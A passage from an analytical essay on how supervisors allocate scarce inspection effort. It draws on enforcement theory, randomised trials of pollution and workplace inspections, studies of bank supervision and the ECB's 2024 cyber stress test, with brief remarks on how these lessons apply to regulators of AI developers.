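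Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this on 114 students who played the part of firms. In one version, compliance cost 200 experimental dollars a round. The watched group faced a 50 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 300, so the expected fine was 150, less than the cost of complying. The other group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50. Each round had a 90 percent chance of leading to another, so players had reason to consider later rounds.

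If a watched player who passes an inspection has a 90 percent chance of release, complying while in that group is the better strategy. Its expected cost over all future rounds, including some violations after release, is about 877, compared with 1,500 for a player who never complies. If the chance of release is only 10 percent, the cost of complying rises to about 1,737, and continuing to pay the fines makes more sense. The chance of release therefore matters as much as the threat of close scrutiny.

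The students responded in the direction the theory predicts, but much less sharply. In the version with a good chance of release, everybody in the watched group should have complied and nobody in the other group should have. Students in the watched group complied 63 percent of the time, and those in the other group 11 percent. Cason and Gangadharan explain this by supposing that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not always.

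Harrington's scheme suggests that a supervisor choosing which inspections to postpone should delay those of banks with clean records and keep those of banks with open findings on schedule. The ECB's case-by-case approach could easily produce the opposite.

Harrington's scheme may also be too slow for a new kind of attack, because it takes several rounds to work. It allows a lot of misconduct too, because firms with middling compliance costs ignore the rules until an inspector catches them. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, points out that targeting has no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies never enters the watched group, so the threat of what would happen there has no effect on it. Friesen finds a cheaper version, in which the regulator moves firms into the watched group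 at random and inspects only that group, but it can't produce high rates of compliance when compliance is expensive.

Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the same puzzle, one that resembles the trade more closely. In their model, the regulator tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. The ECB offered something similar when it said it would consider giving banks more time on older findings outside the areas of the plans. Such a deal gives the supervisor leverage only if it can withdraw the favour from a bank that doesn't deliver. A supervisory team can grant extra time on an old finding to one bank and refuse it to another, so this favour can provide leverage. The postponement of the questionnaire can't, because every bank got it regardless of what it did in return.

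### When a plan is the right thing to ask for

A supervisor faced with a new threat could ask firms for plans, order every firm to take a specific step, or set a result that every firm must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer favour plans when firms vary and results are hard to measure. A sector also counts as varied if its technology changes quickly.

Cyber threats in general seem to meet both conditions. Banks run different mixtures of old and new systems, methods of attack change from month to month, and a year without a breach is weak evidence that a bank is secure. But a particular threat can quickly stop meeting them. Before October 2026, nobody could have written a useful rule about the PHP flaws, and a bank's plan for finding and repairing its exposed software was the best preparation available. After the fixes came out on 21 October, every organisation running the vulnerable versions needed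 to do much the same thing, so CISA was right to give federal agencies a deadline instead of asking how they planned to manage the risk.

The second condition is also less clearly met than it first appears. Coglianese and Lazer accept that a regulator can set targets if it can cheaply measure something closely related to the result. A supervisor can't observe how many attacks a bank would survive, but it can find out how many days the bank takes to install critical fixes. It can also combine methods, as the US Department of Agriculture does by pairing its planning rule for meat plants with limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The ECB could have both asked for plans and set a maximum repair time, though banks would then have had an incentive to prioritize whatever the time limit covered.

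The case for plans depends on firms knowing more than their supervisor. With a new threat, they may know more about their own systems but less about the attackers, since each firm sees only the attacks on itself. A supervisor that asks for plans should probably first tell each firm what it has learned from the others.

Even where a plan is the right instrument, the firm has to write a good one and then carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer treat these as separate decisions. A firm will plan voluntarily if it expects to gain more than the planning costs, and it will carry out the plan voluntarily if the measures pay for themselves. If only the planning is unattractive, the regulator can require the firm to plan and rely on its self-interest to carry the plan out. Massachusetts used this idea as the basis for its toxic chemicals law, which requires firms to look for ways to use less of the chemicals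 but doesn't require them to act on what they find.

If carrying out the plan costs the firm more than it gains, checking the document isn't enough. Coglianese and Lazer think it likely that most firms lack enough incentive both to plan and to carry out their plans. Banks probably have enough incentive for some measures but not others, since a bank wants to keep attackers out but doesn't bear the full cost if its failure stops payments at other banks. An AI developer often has less to gain from a costly plan, so its regulator has more reason to check its conduct as well as its plan.

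However, checking can discourage firms from finding or disclosing improvements that they would be forced to pay for. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks that planning has a 10 percent chance of revealing a way to save $1 million, so it will plan if planning costs less than $100,000. Now add a 10 percent chance that planning reveals something useful only to the public, which the regulator would force the firm to do at a cost of $2 million. The firm's expected gain becomes an expected loss of $100,000, so it would rather not plan. If the law makes it plan anyway, it has a reason to leave the expensive discovery out. A supervisor that only checks whether a bank has kept its promises therefore encourages modest promises, and somebody also has to ask what is missing from them.

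In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the two conditions to AI. They argue that AI tools are too varied and change too quickly for fixed technical rules, and that the harmful outputs may be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They therefore recommend management-based rules, with frequent monitoring, disclosure of test results or even approval of the plan where an AI tool has performed badly before. They add that good results are "never guaranteed".

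### An example with 100 firms

In an invented example, a supervisor has asked 100 firms for plans against a new threat. Sixty will carry out their plans whether or not they expect a check. For each of the other 40, carrying out the plan has a net cost of €2 million, and the penalty if a check finds that they haven't done it is €10 million. These firms will carry out their plans only if the chance of a check is at least 0.2, because the expected penalty is then at least €2 million.

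The supervisor has 4,600 hours. Its routine questionnaire takes 600, reading the 100 plans takes 2,000, and each check at a firm takes 120.

| What the supervisor does | Checks | Chance of a check | Reluctant firms that carry out their plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the questionnaire and checks firms at random | 21 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Drops the questionnaire and reads the plans more closely | 16 | 0.16 | 0 |
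| Keeps the questionnaire, which correctly identifies the 40 | 8, with 8 to spare | 0.20 for the 40 | 40 |
| Keeps the questionnaire, which is stale and flags 40 firms, only 20 of them rightly | 16 | 0.20 for flagged firms, 0.13 for the others | 20 |

If the supervisor drops the questionnaire and leaves the reading as it is, it has 2,600 hours for checks, enough for 21. If it instead spends the 600 freed hours on closer reading, it has 2,000 hours for checks, enough for 16. The expected penalty is then only €1.6 million, so all 40 reluctant firms prefer to risk it rather than carry out their plans, even though the supervisor knows those plans better than before.

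A questionnaire that still identifies the right firms is worth far more than the hours it takes. The supervisor can concentrate on the 40 firms it flags, and eight checks are enough to give each one a 0.2 chance of being checked. When the questionnaire is out of date, eight checks still go to the 40 flagged firms, but half of those firms would have carried out their plans anyway. The other eight checks are too few to put enough pressure on the 20 reluctant firms it missed.

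In this example, the trade is therefore worthwhile only if the supervisor spends the freed hours on verification and the dropped report no longer identifies laggards. Spending the hours on more reading gains nothing from the reluctant firms. If the report still identifies laggards, the supervisor could have kept it and achieved the same compliance with 13 fewer checks.

Lazear's argument relaxes both conditions a little. A supervisor with 16 checks could draw 80 firms by lot, name them, and announce that all the checks will fall on that group. Each of those firms would face a 0.2 chance of being checked, and on average 32 of the 40 reluctant firms would be among them and would comply. By reading more closely, the supervisor would then lose the compliance of eight firms on average, instead of 40.

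By the same arithmetic, 16 checks are enough for 80 firms, so the questionnaire is worth using if it can reliably clear just 20 firms that will carry out their plans anyway. It doesn't have to identify the 40 laggards precisely. Even a fairly old report might be enough. But firms fill in the answers themselves, and a reluctant firm that knows how the supervisor uses them will try to answer like a reliable one.

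Reading the plans is the largest item in the budget. A supervisor could ask every firm to write a plan but read each one only when checking that firm. The American regulator of fish processors does roughly this because it has too few staff to approve plans in advance. If reading the plan adds the usual 20 hours to each check, the supervisor can keep the questionnaire and still make 28 checks, which gives each firm a 0.28 chance of being checked. At that rate, all 40 reluctant firms comply. The supervisor can no longer compare all the plans or correct a willing firm's mistakes early, but it may not need to make the trade at all.

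### How much depends on the assumptions

The result in the first row of the table is fragile. If each check takes 131 hours instead of 120, the supervisor can make only 19, a firm's chance of being checked falls to 0.19, and nobody complies. Nobody complies either if checks miss a quarter of the firms that haven't carried out their plans, because a firm's chance of being caught is then below 0.16.

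These sudden jumps occur because all 40 firms have exactly the same cost and calculate perfectly. Cason and Gangadharan's students didn't behave that way, and real firms' costs vary. Suppose the 40 firms' costs are spread evenly between €1 million and €3 million. Then 22 firms comply if the regulator drops the questionnaire and checks at random, and 12 comply if it spends the hours on closer reading. Random checks are still better, but by ten firms instead of 40. An accurate questionnaire does better than either, because aiming 12 checks at the right 40 firms gives each a 0.3 chance of being checked, which is enough to make them all comply.

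How firms respond also depends on how likely their managers think a check is, and managers have little to go on when a supervisor is responding to a threat for the first time. If they guess a probability of 0.1, the supervisor can make its 21 checks and still have no influence on the 40 firms until after the results come out. The supervisor could publish the number of checks in advance, which costs nothing. Field trials of inspections are a better guide to how firms respond than this arithmetic.

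A €10 million penalty may not be credible either. Harrington's puzzle arose because regulators seldom imposed large fines. Bank supervisors have other powers, such as restricting a bank's growth or making it sell assets, but managers may doubt that a supervisor would use them over an unfinished inventory of servers. If managers expect a penalty of €5 million, the chance of a check must reach 0.4. Random checking would then take 4,800 hours, more than the supervisor has for all its work. With an accurate questionnaire, its 16 checks are just enough to give the 40 reluctant firms that chance of being checked. So weak penalties strengthen the case for keeping any report that still identifies laggards.

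The example also assumes that plans work if firms carry them out. But Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends suggests that a firm can do everything it promised and remain exposed. That possibility is the best argument for closer reading. Suppose some of the plans wouldn't reduce the risk, and closer reading would let the supervisor correct every faulty one. Random checks would get all 100 firms to carry out their plans, including the useless ones, while closer reading would get 60 firms to carry out plans that work. Closer reading would protect more firms only if more than 40 percent of the original plans were useless. That condition is demanding, though perhaps not absurd when the threat is new and nobody has tested the defences against it.

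The table leaves out the firms' own time. Dropping the questionnaire might make it easier for a reluctant firm to carry out its plan. With 16 checks, this would change the outcome if it cut the firm's net cost from €2 million to €1.6 million. If filling in the questionnaire takes about 80 hours, the wages saved are far less than that €400,000 difference. But if the people who fill it in are the only ones who can repair a critical system, their time is worth much more than their wages, and AFME's argument for relief has some force.

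Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could check all of them and wouldn't need lotteries or a questionnaire to choose among them. The difficulty would be finding inspectors who could judge what they saw. Even a check that is certain to happen has little deterrent effect if the inspector can't recognise a bad safety test.

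## What randomised trials show about inspections and audits

The calculation for 100 invented firms depends on a guess about how managers respond to the chance of a check. Researchers have measured how real factories and workplaces respond, using lotteries to choose which ones got an inspector or a better auditor.

### Twice the inspections, slightly less pollution

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in western India, regulates about 20,000 plants and has too few staff to inspect them as often as its rules require. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that began there in August 2009. The board roughly doubled the inspection rate at 480 plants chosen by lottery and kept another 480 on the usual schedule. Both groups had averaged about 1.2 inspections per plant in 2008. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants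 were getting extra visits, so they couldn't treat them differently.

The extra visits hardly reduced pollution. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) shows that they raised the share of readings within the legal limit by two or three percentage points, from about 60 percent, an increase barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the change came from plants that ended up just below the limit when they would otherwise have been just above it, according to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights.

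Most of the plants had installed the equipment the board required. Using it would have cut pollution sharply, but many left it idle even when inspectors came more often. A bank could similarly buy software that detects intruders and assign nobody to read its alerts.

Penalties partly explain the puzzle. The board could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it mainly used these harsh penalties in extreme cases. The supplement's figures imply that even after a reading more than five times the limit, officials took no action about 70 percent of the time. A plant slightly over the limit was much less likely to be penalised. If its chance of a penalty at each visit was 1 percent, a second visit in a year raised its yearly risk only to about 2 percent. Microeconomic Insights compares the system to impounding the car of one speeding driver in a hundred, and argues for milder but more certain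 penalties.

The lottery also sent inspectors to the wrong plants. Inspectors found no more plants at five or ten times the limit in the group with extra visits than in the other group, because the board was already visiting the worst polluters often. When the board chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the trial's result.

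This is good evidence for letting experienced supervisors choose whom to visit, at least when they know something useful about the firms. In Gujarat, dirty plants tended to stay dirty, so past visits were informative. A new cyber threat may expose banks with no previous problems, although a bank that was slow to install last year's fixes will probably be slow this year too.

One plant's file in the supplement shows how much work can follow an inspection. Inspectors visited in September 2008 and the plant did nothing. The board ordered it to close in January 2009, and sixteen days later the plant installed new equipment. The board let it reopen in June, after three more inspections, a second closure order and two changes to the production process. A supervisor that counted only first visits would have left out nearly all the work that led to these changes.

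The researchers also tested a much cheaper measure, a letter reminding plants of their duty to meet the limits. It had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. The plants already knew the limits, so a letter about a new danger might work better, but a general reminder probably won't persuade a firm that has already decided not to act.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

A supervisor without enough specialists may ask firms to hire outside experts to check the firms' measures. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the state pollution board a report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement at 473 plants over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned 233 of the plants to the new rules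 by lottery.

| | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Little oversight | Independent engineers repeat a random 20 percent of measurements, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the re-checks |

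The parts support one another. An auditor assigned at random can't win next year's contract by pleasing the plant. The higher fee matters because an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Plants were paying far less, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. But an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers, so somebody had to repeat some of the measurements.

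Ordinary audits often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. For airborne particles, auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit at 73 percent of plants. Independent engineers found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

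About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the pollution limit hardly changed. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers give a few extreme readings less weight, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

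Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts as a package, so the lottery can't show which part mattered most. Auditors under the new rules had been reporting falling pollution, but their readings rose suddenly when the accuracy bonus began in the second year. That suggests the bonus helped, though other changes at the turn of the year could have contributed.

Under the old system, the board thought the audit reports were unreliable, so it mostly gave them a token review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them. The plans that supervisors collect from firms could lose their value in the same way if supervisors stop reading them closely and firms notice.

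Gujarat's pollution board issued new audit guidelines in January 2015 that included random assignment of auditors, fees that plants can't negotiate and random re-checks, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. Auditors have reason to be lenient when the plants they check choose and pay them. This lesson should carry over to other fields fairly well, because it depends more on who pays the auditor than on the hazard. A security consultant hired by a bank has similar reasons to be lenient, and so does a testing company that an AI developer chooses and pays.

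### Workplace inspections in the United States

Random inspections seem to have done more good in American workplaces than in Gujarat's factories. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces selected at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that weren't selected. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The researchers found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

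Despite its title, the study isn't quite a randomised trial. The researchers knew which workplaces the lottery had selected but had no list of the eligible workplaces it had not selected, so they built a comparison group from workplaces in the same industry and region that had gone two years without an inspection. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates the evidence as moderate, though it notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Levine (2012) told Congress that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which is a large extrapolation from 409 Californian workplaces.

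The same researchers later found lotteries at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Each year, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates. If a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, it entered the number of visits it could manage and software drew that many names at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep a worker off the job) over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. Their sample has 16,141 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, and some workplaces appear in more than one year.

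The analysis planned in advance gave a weaker result. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a report by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection over four years, a 4 percent reduction. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up about 7 percent of the time. This estimate is deliberately conservative because it does not adjust for workplaces that were not selected in the draw but were inspected in a later year.

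Even so, inspections look cheap. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented on the lower estimate of its effect and $1,400 on the higher one. These figures exclude employers' spending on safety.

Several things might explain why the American inspections worked better. OSHA left out workplaces that had recently had a full safety inspection, so its visits were often a workplace's first for some time, whereas the Gujarat trial added visits to an existing schedule. OSHA also typically fined employers for ordinary violations and often reduced the fine if they fixed the problem at once. Employers also gain from having fewer injured workers, while a factory gains little from running its filters. If that last difference matters, inspections should work better on a bank's defences against hackers than on an AI developer's costly safety measures, unless real penalties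 back up inspections of the developer.

The OSHA lotteries show what changes after a visit. They don't measure deterrence, because workplaces didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived. In the invented example, by contrast, the 40 reluctant firms carry out their plans because they fear a visit that may not happen.

### Choosing workplaces from old reports

Johnson and colleagues also used inspection data to simulate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing workplaces differently, though OSHA never tried the alternatives. They used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. Inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many as OSHA's actual programme did. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly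 as well.

To check whether hindsight had inflated the benefits they found, Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on the lists for 2001 to 2006, then used them to choose workplaces from the lists for 2007 to 2010. The benefits were similar, so OSHA could have made these choices with the information it had at the time.

Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) points out that the agency could have got most of the improvement by ranking workplaces by their injuries over four years, and that machine learning adds only a little. A single year is a poor guide because injury rates vary a lot from year to year. A workplace that has one bad year in twenty may top the list that year, but an inspector will find little to correct there. A simple average is also easier to explain to firms than a machine-learning model. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024), in *Making Workplaces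 Safer Through Machine Learning*, acknowledge that a "black box" raises concerns about transparency and fairness.

These methods all need routine reports. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year to learn their injury rates. The data it used were rather old (its 2008 list relied on injuries from 2006), but they worked tolerably well because dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. A supervisor with four years of reports can therefore probably receive the next round a few months late without much harm, but if it keeps cancelling rounds, it will eventually have almost no useful data for choosing firms.

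Firms may also report less once they know that high numbers attract inspectors. OSHA discouraged this by auditing a random sample of the survey's answers and fining employers for inaccurate ones. Those audits found little misreporting, although other studies suggest that some injuries go unreported, especially by small employers. Employers never faced a different rule, so the simulation can't fully show how they would have behaved under one. A supervisor that uses questionnaires to select banks should therefore check some of the answers, including those from banks that look safe.

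### Surprise inspections at Italian banks

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) examines unexpected inspections of Italian banks. The selection of banks was close to random, though not a true lottery. After an inspection, banks became more likely to reclassify loans as non-performing, meaning the borrower has stopped paying or probably will. Passalacqua and colleagues infer that banks hide loan losses and keep lending to weak firms unless an inspector looks. Inspected banks then lent less for a while and changed their lending policies.

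A supervisor that relied on the banks' reports would have believed their loans were healthier than they were. Recorded bad loans rose after inspections because banks had admitted to them, so a similar rise in reported security weaknesses might be good news.

Desk work can also uncover problems. Brazil's central bank uses software to support its supervision. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik find in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* that the resulting supervisory actions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported. The banks also tightened credit to less creditworthy firms. This isn't a randomised trial either, but it suggests that a supervisor can get results without visiting every bank. Such software presumably needs a steady supply of reports.

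### What carries over to a fast threat

None of these studies tested whether extra inspections are worth the routine work given up for them. The Gujarat board added inspections without cutting routine work, and the researchers raised money to pay the auditors. OSHA's lotteries compared an inspection with no inspection. The results therefore suggest what an extra check is worth, but a supervisor has to subtract the value of whatever work it drops to make room for that check. The studies also didn't require firms to write a plan, so they can't show whether a plan makes a later check more useful.

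The hazards in these trials were also easier to deal with than threats like hacking. Engineers can measure the particles in a chimney on any working day, and one factory's filters work regardless of what its neighbours install. But improving security at half the banks may move the attacks to the other half.

Another difficulty is that both the trials and the inspections were slow. Johnson and colleagues counted injuries over five years, and the auditor trial took two. OSHA inspectors had visited only 18 percent of the workplaces selected by lottery by the end of each list's calendar year, and 73 percent by the end of the following year. The PHP emergency was over in 79 days. A supervisor that takes as long as OSHA to organise its visits can't use them to deal with one particular flaw, but it can still check whether banks generally repair flaws quickly.

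The percentages from these trials are therefore poor forecasts for cybersecurity, and even worse ones for AI developers. The findings about incentives are more useful, because the problems they identify are not specific to pollution. Auditors skewed their reports when the plants chose and paid them, and moderate polluters ignored visits that seldom led to a penalty.

### A trial of the trade

A supervisor could test the trade on the firms it already oversees. Suppose it asks all 100 of its firms for a targeted plan. It draws lots to choose which 50 firms may postpone the routine questionnaire. In a separate draw, it chooses which 50 plans inspectors will verify in the first six months, leaving the other 50 for the next six. A supervisor with few inspectors would have to spread out the visits anyway, so choosing the order by lot adds little burden.

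| | Questionnaire on time | Questionnaire postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors verify the plan in months 1 to 6 | 25 firms | 25 firms |
| Inspectors verify the plan in months 7 to 12 | 25 firms | 25 firms |

Comparing the table's rows shows what early verification achieves, and comparing its columns shows whether relief helps firms protect themselves. Duflo and colleagues combined their two Gujarat trials in a similar way, using a lottery to assign extra inspections among plants under both the old and new audit rules. The top right cell is the best version of the trade, since firms get relief and inspectors check what they did with it. In the bottom right, firms get the same relief, but for six months the supervisor has only their plans to go on.

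The supervisor should measure the results at the end of month six, before the later visits begin. People who don't know which group a firm belongs to should run the same test at all 100 firms. They could scan internet-facing systems for known flaws, or test whether one important measure from each plan works. Grading the plans or counting the problems inspectors find would not give a fair comparison.

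A trial of only a hundred firms could miss a worthwhile improvement, so a disappointing result wouldn't prove that verification is useless. Suppose the chosen measure works at 60 percent of the firms that inspectors haven't yet visited. Verification would have to raise that share to about 84 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, using the usual 5 percent threshold for a false alarm. Comparing only the 25 firms in the top right of the table with the 25 in the bottom left would require a rise to above 90 percent.

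The supervisor can learn more from the same firms by randomly choosing which measures in each plan to verify early. If each plan contains ten measures and inspectors verify five early, the trial covers 1,000 measures. It could then detect a rise in the success rate from 60 to about 69 percent, provided that success with one measure does little to predict success with others at the same firm, after accounting for how good the firm is overall. A bank might learn which five measures the inspectors have chosen and move its engineers onto them, which would make verification look more effective than it is. Keeping some firms free of early visits would help reveal this, because the neglected measures at visited firms would do worse than the same kinds of measures at unvisited firms.

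If the supervisor keeps the order of visits secret, as OSHA did, the trial measures only the effect of a visit. To measure deterrence as well, the supervisor could truthfully tell one random group of firms that they have a 40 percent chance of an early visit and another that they have a 10 percent chance, then compare the groups before any inspector arrives.

Supervisors may reasonably hesitate to leave a dangerous bank's place in the queue to chance, so they could visit the ten banks that worry them most straight away and draw lots among the other 90. The trial would then provide no evidence about the worst ten. Supervisors should also share urgent security advice with the banks that are waiting. This would probably narrow the difference between the groups and make the benefit of verification harder to detect, but that drawback is worth accepting in an emergency.

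There are too few leading AI developers for a regulator to usefully divide them into groups. The regulator could still randomly select some of the safety measures each company has promised, and have its own staff or randomly assigned testers check them.

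## What happened to banks when supervisors' attention moved

The attention supervisors pay to a bank often changes for reasons unrelated to that bank's health, such as when the supervisors' office moves, another bank nearby gets into trouble, or a scheduled examination is due. Supervisors haven't tested the trade-off by assigning attention at random, but researchers have used these changes as natural experiments. Most of this work concerns ordinary financial risk at American banks, but one study looks at cyber risk at large euro area banks.

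### What extra hours did at American banks

In the study that measures attention most directly, Eisenbach and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2022) matched Federal Reserve supervisors' weekly time sheets from 1998 to 2014 with what happened to about 770 banking groups. Supervisors spent about 1,500 hours a year on the average group, less than one full-time job, and about 300 hours on groups with under $10 billion in assets.

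Supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, sometimes for reasons researchers can't see in the data, so Eisenbach and colleagues used three "instruments", which are things that change the hours of supervision a bank gets without otherwise affecting its prospects.

The hours supervisors spend on a bank depend partly on how busy they are with other banks. Each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks supervises its own district with its own staff, so a bank can lose hours because others in its district have grown or run into trouble. Supervisors also pay special attention to roughly the five largest banks in their district. Those banks get about 86 percent more hours than banks of the same size and rating that rank lower because their districts have more large banks. Hours also vary with the examination calendar. Small, simple, well-rated banks need an examination only every other year, so a bank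 that had one last year usually gets far fewer hours this year.

The instrument based on busy supervisors has a weakness, since a regional slump could both distract the supervisors and hurt the bank. The study adjusts for each bank's current rating, which should reflect most of the damage from a slump. The other two instruments don't have this problem.

The main outcome is "severe stress", meaning that a bank fails or gets one of the two worst supervisory ratings. About 5.3 percent of banks suffer it each year. Eisenbach and colleagues report that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress the following year by 2.3 percentage points on average. The reduction is about 8 points at the riskiest banks and close to zero at banks with the best rating. Used separately, the three instruments give average reductions of 1.9, 5.9 and 3.0 points, but the differences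 between them could be due to chance.

The figures for doubling are probably somewhat too high. The 2.3 points correspond to a whole unit on the model's logarithmic scale, but a doubling is only about 0.7 of a unit, which would give about 1.6 points. The estimates also describe small changes better than large ones. For outright failure, the same method implies that doubling hours cuts the risk by about one point, which is more than the entire initial risk of 0.5 percent.

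Supervisors assign the ratings that partly define severe stress, so the result might reflect their opinions as much as the banks' health. But extra supervisory hours also made failures and very low profits less likely, and those don't depend on anyone's opinion. Closely supervised banks were less likely to set aside unusually large sums for bad loans, but more likely to have high running costs, probably because satisfying supervisors is expensive.

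### What the shift to large banks cost the small ones

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by about half. Adjusted for bank size and rating, supervisory hours rose by about 90 percent at banks with at least $10 billion in assets but fell by more than 20 percent at smaller banks. Eisenbach and colleagues used their model to estimate what would have happened without this shift.

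| Banks | Estimated effect of the shift on the yearly chance of severe stress |
|---|---|
| Large banks | 0.12 points lower |
| Smaller banks | 1.10 points higher |
| All banks, counted equally | 0.88 points higher |
| All banks, weighted by their assets | 0.02 points higher |

The shift may well have been worthwhile if trouble at a giant bank can bring down others, but if the harm only grows in proportion to a bank's assets, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. These results come from simulations, because so many other rules for large banks changed after 2008 that a simple before-and-after comparison would be useless.

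The harm from moving attention is similarly hidden, because it is spread thinly over places that nobody is watching any more, while the benefits appear at the closely watched banks or threats. A supervisor that judged the shift only by how large banks fared would have called it a success.

The estimates also suggest taking the hours from the best-rated banks, which would be hurt least by losing them. Supervisors seem reluctant to do so. They already give the worst-rated banks more than three times as many hours as the best-rated ones, but their choices imply that they put less weight on preventing distress at risky banks than at safe ones. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that supervisors may exaggerate very small risks or underestimate large ones. Rules that require a minimum number of examinations at every bank might also explain some of the pattern.

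Correcting this tilt would mostly shift risk from lower-rated banks to the others. In the simulation, the chance of severe stress falls by about 4.4 percentage points at banks rated 3 or worse and rises by about 0.6 points at the rest. The average falls by less than 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. A good overall rating is also weak evidence that a bank can handle a new threat, since a bank with sound loans can have terrible computer systems.

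Hiring more supervisors would avoid the dilemma, but it takes years, so in a fast emergency an agency has only the specialists it already employs. The study's measure of how scarce supervisors' hours were rose by more than half from 2006 to 2009 and didn't return to its 2006 level until 2014. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its aftermath if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with its 2014 staff.

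They also roughly calculate whether more staff would be worth the money. A 1 percent increase in the budgets of the three main federal bank supervisors would cost about $47 million a year and reduce expected bankruptcy costs by about $270 million. The second figure comes from applying an estimate that relies heavily on small banks to $19 trillion of assets, most of which belong to very large banks, so the true benefit could be much smaller. But the extra staff would still be worth the money if the benefit were only a fifth as large.

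### When examiners left or came less often

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines something closer to a breakdown in supervision than the hours study, which concerns different levels of attention within a working system. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in part of the American South moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and much of its supervisory staff quit. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks and grew faster than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

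This is strong evidence that firms notice when nobody is supervising them, but it probably overstates the harm from a short postponement. The office lost people who knew the institutions well, and hiring replacements couldn't restore that knowledge. The ECB's supervisory teams, by contrast, stayed in place in 2026 and kept talking to their banks.

Rezende and Wu (2014) study a smaller difference in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*. American law generally requires a full examination of a commercial bank every 12 months but allows up to 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Comparing banks close to the legal cut-offs, they found that more frequent examinations led to higher profits and fewer loan losses. The six-month difference is close to the ECB's five-month postponement, but an examination is much more demanding than a questionnaire, and the American difference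 recurs in every cycle. The study is therefore better evidence on the harm from delaying inspections than on the harm from postponing a questionnaire once.

More attention helps only if supervisors act on what they learn. In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025), Correia, Luck and Verner find that American supervisors anticipated most bank failures. Stricter supervision made troubled banks admit losses, pay smaller dividends and close sooner, though it also reduced lending. If supervisors usually know which banks are in trouble, they may do more good by following up than by reading more. They may not know this when a cyber threat is new, so they would have to do some of both.

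### The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test

The closest evidence on supervisors' attention to an AI-relevant threat is a test of how well banks could recover from a cyberattack. The ECB announced the test in March 2023 and ran it from January to July 2024. In the scenario, an attacker had already compromised a bank's critical systems, and the bank had to show it could activate its emergency procedures and restore its main operations from backups.

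All 109 banks then under direct ECB supervision filled in a self-assessment with 395 items. At 28 of them, supervisors also checked the answers on site and examined internal procedures closely, and these banks had to carry out a real recovery of their systems. No bank could pass or fail. The ECB published only a general summary and promised that the results wouldn't directly change its guidance on how much capital each bank should hold. But it used the findings in its annual review of each bank, which can lead to higher capital requirements, so banks had some reason to worry about a poor result.

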